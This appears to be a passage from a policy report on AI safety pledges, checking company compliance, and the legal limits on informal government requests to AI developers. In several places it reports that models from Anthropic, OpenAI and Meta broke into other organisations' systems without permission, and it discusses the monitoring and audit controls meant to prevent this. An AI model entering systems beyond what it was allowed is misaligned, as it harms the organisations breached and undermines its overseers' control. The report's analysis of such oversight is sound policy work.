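A low score does not prove a broken promise either. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. The commitment on securing model weights had the lowest average, and companies have good reason to be discreet about how they guard them. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. Giving the data company Palantir zero in one calculation and full marks in the other would produce exactly this gap. With only 16 companies, one doubtful judgement can shift an average considerably.

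Many judgements were doubtful. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76%. Companies earned about half of the points, so random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time, and the scorers were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of this on the wording. For example, they could not say what would count as "protecting children", so they gave Meta the point for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

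Companies also earned points without doing much. The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, because companies that made no such models could not fail it. All 16 got a point for joining a forum that shares safety information, since they all belonged to a government consortium. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information, through their testing agreements. Scoring companies on membership therefore produces much better results than scoring them on what they do as members.

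OpenAI missed five of the 30 possible points, including the one for empowering its trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to show that it had such a team and had given it adequate resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection did. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. OpenAI had the best overall score, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have missed that it failed the indicator closest to its later trouble.

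### The accord of 29 September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the White House accord, a pledge that he also signed. He discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for China's president, according to news reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Administration officials helped shape the text before the executives agreed to it at a lunch.

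The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four "layers" of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team, which the company must "empower", makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
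3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Signers also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The point about hacking responded to recent events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents.

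Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI signed with Zuckerberg, Huang and Trump. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, though both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

Six competitors could accept this text partly because it leaves so much open. It has no penalties, dates or test for when a control is good enough, and its four points don't include a promise to publish what an auditor finds. But the layers are more concrete than much of the 2023 pledge. For example, an outsider can more easily find out whether a company has an auditor than whether it is "protecting children".

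Besides calling the accord "morally binding", Trump compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The praise weakens any suggestion that officials will police the companies. Duball quotes him as saying that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which is odd because the agreement's third point depends on outsiders doing so.

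A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could have grounds to act against a company that advertises an audit it never had. Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, although he later chose its chairman to help lead his AI task force.

The signers disagreed with the White House about how much the accord settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time", but Trump opposes new rules, and senators blocked an AI bill on the day of the signing (see "Choosing between a request and a rule").

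### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president, the secretaries of defence and the Treasury, and Sacks are also members, as Ruberry reported.

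The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this started the 120 days it has to settle how the government should handle AI. That puts the deadline at 12 February 2027, eleven days later than if the count had begun with Trump's announcement. The members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building the system for the incident reports described in "Settling who is told of a new capability first".

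On 3 December the task force met the six signers and agreed on dates. SpaceX has replaced xAI on the list; Musk runs both. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

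Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to a "nonbinding accord". Deadlines make a pledge easier to check, but the December wording is looser than September's. The companies' promise to "empower" an internal team became a promise to "form" one, and the "independent" auditor became an "external" one. The September promises still stand, so a checker should hold the companies to the stricter wording.

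### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House accord, governments and companies signed a different pledge in Paris. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) opens with general statements, such as that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signers also promised shutdown mechanisms for AI systems, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the document lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

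The signers include the leaders of France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and the call remains open to others (Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026)). Neither the United States nor China signed. The governments that signed accepted that AI safety is partly their responsibility, whereas the four layers of the White House accord apply only to companies. But France and Canada can threaten or offer an American developer less than the US government can.

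Only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed both pledges.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | 80% | Signed | Signed |
| Google | 77% | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | 73% | No | Signed |
| Amazon | 67% | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | 50% | Signed | No |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | Signed | No |

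Microsoft and Amazon scored higher than Nvidia, or as high as Meta, on the earlier pledge, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a company behaves worse than its rivals.

### A procedure for checking a pledge

Anyone can do most of this check using public documents, and an official drafting a pledge can follow the same steps to fix its weak points before anyone signs.

1. Turn each promise into something observable. "Empower a team" might become "the head of the team has the written authority to stop a launch". If two people would disagree about whether a company has met the test, rewrite it.
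2. Fix a date. If the promise has none, choose a reasonable one and announce it in advance.
3. Name who checks. The best candidate can see the evidence and does not depend on the company for money.
4. Compare with the counterfactual. Record what the company was already doing on the day before it signed, and count only the difference. "What central banks achieved when they asked for lasting change" describes better methods for cases with a comparison group.
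5. Record the non-signers, and ask them the same questions.

The fourth step is easier for a pledge than for a private request, because a company's old web pages and safety reports show what it had already promised or done. Wang and colleagues released their evidence for every score, which gives a starting point for all the accord's signers except xAI, though the evidence is nearly two years old. Anthropic's web page listing what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments is also useful, though a company that keeps such a page decides for itself what counts as fulfilment.

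### The December deadlines line by line

Each of the five promises can be met on paper.

| Promise | Evidence to ask for | How a company could comply without changing its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, 31 December | Its head, staff and budget, and its power to stop a launch | Give existing safety staff a new name |
| External auditor, 31 December | The contract's scope, the auditor's access and the date of its first report | Sign a narrow contract, or relabel an evaluator it already uses |
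| Roadmap for controls, 31 December | A public document with a date for each step | Publish general intentions |
| Minimum standards, 31 January | The text, and a decision that staff changed because of it | Write down current practice |
| Board review, 31 January | The date, the members' names and what they concluded | Hold a short meeting, or none |

Every signer presumably already employs people who work on model safety, so the first promise depends on what the new team can do that its members could not do in September. The New York Times report about OpenAI suggests the right test, which is whether the team can delay a launch when executives disagree with it, and whether it has ever done so. Only the company's staff and directors can reliably say whether it has, so the outside auditor should ask them.

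The auditor is the hardest of the five to fake, because another organisation has to accept the job and can confirm that it did. But the companies have agreed only to hire one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report a year later. The company also pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see. Before the accord existed, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and it could point to them as its auditors. If it did, the accord would have added nothing by the deadline, although a continuing audit would still be new. Checkers should ask for the date of the first report and whether the auditor can publish without the company's approval.

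The third promise is to announce a plan, so a company keeps it fully by publishing one. A roadmap is still useful because its dates become the next promises to check. Whoever reads the six roadmaps in January should count the steps that have both a date and a result outsiders can observe. For example, the controls are supposed to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, so a company could promise to publish the number of such incidents every quarter. An auditor would need to confirm the number, since a company that monitors its models badly will find fewer incidents.

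Minimum standards come closest to governing conduct, because companies must have them "in place" by the deadline. But each of the six companies writes its own, and these may have little in common. Strict and lax companies can both comply by describing what they already do. The signers have promised to meet regularly on standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on one or two common minimums, such as testing every model in an environment with no route to the internet, and let each company add its own. The common minimums would probably be weak, for the same reason that the accord is, but outsiders could at least see which companies went beyond them.

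The board review is the weakest promise, because a company that only "aims" to hold a meeting can skip it without breaking its word. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, so its meeting might have taken place anyway. Directors are also due to review compliance by the day the standards take effect, perhaps before the auditor has reported, so they will have little to review beyond what managers tell them. A second review, after the auditor's first report, would be more useful.

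The working group run by Clayton and Cairncross has the best access for checking whether the companies keep their pledges. The task force's deadline falls about two weeks after the last of the companies' dates, so its members could include the results in their report. However, they would be judging an agreement that the president has already praised, and some of the evidence will be confidential. An outside group could publish its own list on 1 February, using the questions in the table, and mark each answer as independently confirmed, stated only by the company, or missing. Using three marks instead of two would partly avoid a problem in the scoring by Wang and colleagues, who gave the same zero to a company that had done nothing and to one that had kept its work private.

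The group should send the same questions to Microsoft and Amazon as a rough comparison, because both companies face many of the same commercial and legal pressures as the signers. If Microsoft and Amazon also hired outside auditors over the winter, the accord probably deserves less of the credit.

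## Keeping a request within the law

An American official needs no legal power to ask a company to delay a product. But the First Amendment limits the pressure officials can apply when a request affects what people say or publish. Other laws apply if the request turns into a rule, or if competitors agree to hold back products.

### Where persuasion ends

The Supreme Court distinguished persuasion from coercion in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and gave the lists to the police. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but one distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the publishers sued. The Court ruled for them because the distributor had reasonably taken the notices as threats.

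The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks, and was investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that she would be less interested in their unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She then sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. All nine justices agreed that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim, though they had to assume that its allegations were true. Officials violate the First Amendment if they mean to punish or suppress speech and a firm could reasonably see their conduct, in context, as a threat to use government power against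 it.

The justices considered Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's coercive whether one calls it a threat or an inducement. So even if Breton and Wintrobe are right that firms comply in return for favours, officials cannot avoid the problem by promising leniency instead of punishment. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal did not help Vullo, because her power to enforce the law did not allow her to use enforcement to bargain over the NRA's advocacy.

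Lower courts usually weigh four factors, none of which is decisive, as The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* explains:

- the official's tone
- the official's power over the firm
- whether the firm took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned consequences

Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that courts should not let this list replace the basic question of whether the official made a threat. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that coercion violates the First Amendment only if it also burdens somebody's speech. Her point matters for AI because officials might force a company to delay a model without suppressing anyone's speech.

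### Who can sue

Four weeks after Vullo, the Court decided Murthy v. Missouri. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Six justices held that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, so the Court never decided whether the officials had coerced anyone. The users wanted an injunction, so they had to show that a particular official was likely to cause a particular platform to restrict them again. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started before officials asked, which made it hard to attribute any one removal to the officials. Three justices dissented because they thought at least one user had standing.

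The majority wanted to know what would have happened without the government's pressure. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would also have trouble showing that the pressure made a difference, because OpenAI had reportedly planned two more weeks of testing anyway. The NRA's case was easier because Vullo had named the group in her letters and insurers had dropped it. A developer that officials press directly would also find it easier to show standing than its customers would.

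### Whether releasing a model is speech

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not the model's weights. They rely on cases about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that source code is speech, because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but did not extend this protection to object code, which only machines read. The court later withdrew its opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Two other appeals courts also protected source code but allowed the government to regulate what the code does.

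Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code because nobody discusses them number by number. They expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model, partly because the First Amendment also protects listeners. But in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Courts have therefore not settled whether opening a model to the public counts as speech by the company.

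If it does, an informal hold could be harder to defend than a licensing law. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for model releases because it would include procedural safeguards for developers. A developer that gives in to a threat made by phone gets no written reasons, deadline or appeal, and in Bantam Books the Court criticised Rhode Island's scheme for lacking such safeguards. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would face a much stricter test, requiring the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

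Officials run the least legal risk when they ask what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computers. They run more risk when they ask a developer to change what the model tells people about politics. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* warns that governments can push companies into such changes by threatening regulation or withholding benefits. A developer's own criticism of the government is protected speech, whether or not its models' output is.

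### The federal ban on Anthropic's products

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department centered on such criticism. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and keep it out of federal work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all business with the company. The U.S.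 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these events as undisputed.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the department had relied on two supply-chain laws and challenges under one of them go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law.

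In a retaliation case, the company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, and the government must then show that it would have done the same anyway. Government lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have worried the department just as much. Lin rejected this, partly because officials had complained in their memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had accepted the same two restrictions while giving the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin also found no evidence that the department had considered less intrusive measures, as the law required, and no legal basis for banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

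The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found that the company cannot alter a model once the department has it, but Katsas's concern could also apply to changes made before delivery. The courts disagreed partly because they were interpreting different laws. But the Washington majority also found no violation of the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), so the courts disagree about whether the department punished speech as well.

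The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the ruling stands, suppliers will have to consider whether officials could later cite a refusal as a reason to distrust them.

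### The factors applied to the GPT-5.6 request

Hegseth controlled the contracts, and his demand in February set a deadline and named two penalties. Its only real defence is that the department was acting as a customer, and Lin accepted that the department may choose its suppliers. The June request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 is less clear-cut.

- **Tone:** Press accounts describe a request, and a White House official later denied that OpenAI needed permission to launch. This points to persuasion, but the wording of the request is not public.
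- **Power:** The two White House offices that asked could not block a launch themselves. But the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models offline 13 days before the request became public, and the Rhode Island commission also depended on other officials to punish anyone. This points towards coercion.
- **The firm's perception:** OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and had reportedly begun cooperating before the order against Anthropic. This points weakly to persuasion, because a company that needs officials' goodwill would be unlikely to say it felt threatened.
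- **Consequences:** Nobody has reported that officials threatened OpenAI, which is the best evidence for persuasion. Jeffrey Kessler's remark in July that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" would count against officials in a later case.

A court would probably find that officials persuaded OpenAI rather than coerced it. Even if it found coercion, OpenAI would still have to show that the officials meant to suppress speech, and their reported concern was hacking. A threat can have a different purpose, as in October 2008, when officials prepared an explicit threat for a meeting with banks because they wanted the banks to accept capital.

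A request from the Super Intelligence Force would look worse on the second factor. Ruberry reported that the task force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). CBS News reported in October that the FTC had been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had subpoenaed documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation has a legitimate subject, since both companies' models broke into other organisations' systems. But a developer that receives a request from the chairman while answering his agency's subpoenas may reasonably wonder whether the two are connected, as Lloyd's did with Vullo. Another member of the task force should make the request and should not discuss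 the investigation.

### Rules and meetings

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency must usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule can bind anyone. General statements of policy are exempt, but courts look at how an agency uses a document as well as what the agency calls it. In Appalachian Power v. EPA (2000), the appeals court in Washington set aside environmental guidance because officials were treating it as binding. The leveraged lending guidance faced a similar objection under a different law.

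A request about one launch is unlikely to count as such a rule. The unpublished August framework for early access would come closer if officials began to penalise developers that ignored it. Even then, the Act does not cover the president and exempts military and foreign affairs from notice and comment, and Congress has excluded most export control decisions from it. Officials can therefore make a request from the White House and back it with an export order, with little risk that a court will apply the ordinary rules of procedure to either. A challenger could still claim that the order violates the Constitution or, as Legion LegalTech argues, exceeds the department's legal power.

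The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that federal officials set up or use to get collective advice, if some members are from outside the federal government. Such a group needs a charter and a balanced membership. It must announce its meetings and usually open them to the public, though officials can close a meeting for reasons such as national security. The Act does not apply if officials only inform the people present or ask each for an individual opinion, so the bank meeting of April 2026 probably fell outside it. The Federal Reserve is exempt from the Act regardless, but the Treasury is not.

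Officials who showed the draft framework to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were probably also safe if they collected separate comments. Asking the three companies to agree on a text would be riskier. The Super Intelligence Force may have to follow the Act if David Sacks, who is a member, isn't a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee, because the exemption for groups of officials covers only those staff. However, a court held in 2005 that outsiders with no vote or veto do not count as members.

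### When rivals hold back together

"Judging whether a request will be obeyed" explained why a developer would rather delay a model if its rivals do the same. Competition law makes a joint delay difficult to arrange. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to keep products off the market could easily be one. Customers who win a case can recover three times their losses.

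Acting in the public interest is a weak defence to an antitrust charge. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Official encouragement does not help much either. When oil companies claimed that officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, the Court held in 1940 that tacit approval gave them no immunity.

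Each developer may accept a request on its own, but the legal risk grows when officials tell each developer what the others will do. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter proposing restrictions on how cinemas showed their films. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received it. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from their parallel acceptance, without proof that they had spoken to each other. An official who passes messages between OpenAI and Google could create similar evidence of an agreement.

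The White House accord carries less risk, because each signer promised to install its own controls and none promised to delay a product. Companies that want to agree on a delay have a few forms of legal cover:

- **A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act:** The government sponsors the agreement and supervises its meetings, and firms that follow it gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chairman, must first find that no less restrictive arrangement would do. The government used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020. Congress designed it mainly to help firms produce things, so its use for holding a model back would be untested.
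- **A business review letter:** The Justice Department can tell firms whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter does not stop customers from suing.
- **The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats:** It protects companies that exchange information about attacks and defences, but not an agreement about launch dates.
- **A binding order:** Companies that must obey the government have not made a private agreement, though they lose the freedom to refuse.

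### Why firms rarely sue

Anthropic sued only after the government had penalized it, when it had little goodwill left to protect. It estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it in alarm. A developer that has received only a request can avoid such penalties and their effects by agreeing to a short delay, and it will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while several technology companies gave the court their views through trade associations.

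Courts are also slow compared with AI releases, and an injunction cannot shorten the wait once the model is out. Lin issued a temporary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a court, but OpenAI's wait had lasted only 13 days.

Damages are hard to obtain. The Supreme Court held in Egbert v. Boule (2022) that people cannot sue federal officials personally for damages over First Amendment retaliation. The NRA could seek damages from Vullo because she worked for a state, but it lost in 2025, seven years after the events, when an appeals court gave her qualified immunity. This defence protects officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Later officials will find it harder to use now that the Supreme Court has decided Vullo.

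### Britain and the EU

In Britain, a company can ask a court to review an unlawful act by a public body, usually within three months, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects its freedom of expression. In the EU, the Court of Justice decided in 2018 that it will not normally annul a non-binding recommendation, though a firm may still be able to challenge the recommendation's validity through a national court. The EU position on competition resembles the American one. The Court of Justice held in 2003 that companies remain liable when a government only encourages them to restrict competition, but are protected when the law leaves them no choice.

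### Tests before asking and before answering

An official drafting a request should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Would I ask for the same thing if the company had never criticised the government?
- Does the request concern what the model can do, and not the opinions it expresses?
- Have I put the reason and an end date in writing?
- Have I said that the company may refuse, and have my colleagues agreed not to punish it?
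- Does the person asking have no open investigation, contract or licence application involving the company?
- Am I asking each company separately, without passing on its rivals' answers?

An official who cannot accept a refusal should use a legal power and meet its conditions. Hegseth might have avoided some of the faults Lin found if his department had considered narrower measures and written down why they would not work.

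A firm that receives a request should protect its position before it decides:

- Ask which office is asking, whether it claims any legal power and when the request ends. If the answer comes by telephone, confirm it by email.
- Record the launch date and list of first users planned before the call. A court would need them to judge whether the request changed anything.
- Write down any mention of investigations, contracts or licences, in the words the official used.
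- Decide without discussing launch dates with competitors, and keep a note of the company's own reasons.
- If the company agrees under protest, say so at the time. A court that later asks whether it felt threatened will give less weight to a complaint that first appears in a lawsuit.

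## Who answers for an informal request

Companies rarely take a request to court, so judges seldom decide whether officials acted well. The three conditions for accountability in "Turning requests into pledges and checking that they are kept" (visible conduct, a duty to justify it, and consequences) apply to officials as much as to companies. Rost treats legitimacy as separate from accountability and dependent on whether officials justify a decision with reasons that the people it binds could accept. A lawful and even wise request can still lack both accountability and legitimacy.

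Critics of informal pressure tend to combine several complaints that should be considered separately, because a good reply to one may not answer another.

### Reasons, appeals and records

The White House published no reasons when it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the free-market Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complained that nobody knew what had made the year's withheld models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration did not seem to know which precautions would satisfy it.

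The best argument for officials withholding their reasons is that secrecy protects defenders. An official who explains exactly how a model breaks into a system also teaches attackers. That justifies withholding methods and the names of products that still have the flaw, but not the general reason for a request. Officials can disclose a general concern without such details, as federal agencies did in December when they announced that AI had exposed weaknesses in some cryptography but didn't name an algorithm. By the time OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, the press had already reported that hacking ability was the concern, so official silence about it protected nobody.

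In April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. The company had nobody to appeal to and could only keep talking to the officials who had objected. Ball describes the usual alternative in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses a drug, it must explain why in writing, on grounds that Congress has listed, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Five Democratic senators asked for something similar in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) of 3 August. They wanted to know how a developer could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take and who would reconsider it.

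Defenders of requests can answer that an official can withdraw a mistaken one with a phone call, whereas bank regulators took more than twelve years to withdraw their guidance on leveraged lending. This is a good answer for short holds like OpenAI's 13-day wait, since few appeals would have finished sooner. It is weaker when officials have no reason to look at their request again. Anthropic's expansion went ahead after about five weeks, and the public never learned whether the company had satisfied the officials or they had dropped their objection.

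Accounts of the calls before the order of 12 June conflict over how long officials gave Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Both sides had a reason to present events in their own favour, and a dated note of what the officials asked would have settled much of the disagreement. The senators also asked how the administration documents the changes it requests from developers, "formally or informally", to comply with federal records laws.

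Freedom of information requests can only reach documents that exist and that the law covers. The law does not cover the president's closest advisers, whose records normally stay closed until at least five years after the president leaves office. Written documents leave more of a trace, even when officials refuse to release them. Bot Mutiny describes the index of 30 withheld records that the government had to produce in Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the August framework, which would not have listed a telephone call. Because of the index, the public knows the framework's title, date and length, and a judge can examine the grounds for keeping it secret.

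An official who calls a company with a request can write a note that evening recording what they asked and what the company answered. Speed is the usual excuse for having no record, but it can only excuse not taking notes during the call. A better argument is that officials and executives may speak more frankly if nobody is taking notes, which justifies leaving the rest of the discussion out of the note.

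### Favoured firms, absent parties and blame

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out when they briefed companies on the August framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry feared firms outside the briefing would know too little about the reviews to volunteer for them. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a history of using its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment.

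In the spring, too, officials seem to have treated the two leading developers unequally. Ball recalls in *Leviathan Waking* that in late April David Sacks argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. At about the same time, the White House was opposing wider access to Mythos. Officials had a reason to distinguish the two models, because intruders had already gained access to Mythos. But without a published standard, a rival could not tell whether officials were responding to the intrusion or to their quarrel with Anthropic.

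Officials are justified in talking to the largest developers first, because only a few companies build frontier models and consulting everyone would often make officials too late. Neither reason justifies withholding a finished text from the others, since publishing one takes very little time.

Some of the people affected by an informal request have no part in the discussions about it. The organisations that waited for Mythos in May included operators of power and water systems, and the White House was discussing their access with Anthropic. Officials were able to consult more widely. In the week their objection became known, they were also inviting companies from several industries to "table reads" of possible guidance on AI, The Next Web reported. Foreign users are even less involved. Chatham House warned that a "trusted partners" scheme limited to certain countries, which governments had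 discussed at the G7, would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

White House officials answer to an elected president and, less directly, to Congress. An American water company can therefore complain to its senators, if it knows that officials caused the delay. This accountability does not help a British bank, because neither its customers nor its government can vote an American official out.

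The last complaint is that an informal request lets the company and the government blame each other. OpenAI told its customers that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House later denied that the company had needed its permission. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) had already described the United States as running what was essentially a licensing regime while officially denying it. Suppose criminals had used GPT-5.6 to attack a hospital a week after its launch. Officials could have said that OpenAI alone decided to release it, and OpenAI could have pointed to two weeks of government tests. If the attack had come during the delay, through a flaw that the model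 would have helped the hospital find, OpenAI could have blamed the request, and officials could have replied that the company was free to refuse.

The reply about elected leaders is strongest when a leader takes personal responsibility, as Trump did with the September accord. "I signed it as president," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Voters who think the accord is too weak know whom to blame. The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, and a voter who disliked it would have struggled to find out who made the decision.

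### The same argument in central banking

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a central bank may use great power without facing voters, but only on certain conditions. Legislators should give it a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. It should publish the principles by which it uses its discretion, and leave large choices about who gains and who loses to elected politicians. Legislators should also decide in advance what happens when an emergency pushes it to the limits of its powers.

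Moral suasion lets an agency go beyond its mandate without anyone deciding that it should. The Bank of England did so in 1973, when it organised a rescue of lenders it did not supervise. On Tucker's test, the Federal Reserve was on safe ground in April 2026 when it warned banks about cyber risk, because supervising banks is its job. Choosing which companies could use Mythos would have been outside that job. White House staff are less of a problem for Tucker because they work for an elected president. But they can still go beyond what Congress has authorised, and that is hard to detect when a request is unpublished.

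A central bank that joins a government's request also risks its independence. During the Second World War the Federal Reserve agreed to hold down interest rates on government bonds so the Treasury could borrow cheaply. The Treasury wanted to continue the arrangement after the war, and the Fed did not get out of it until 1951, when inflation had become a serious problem.

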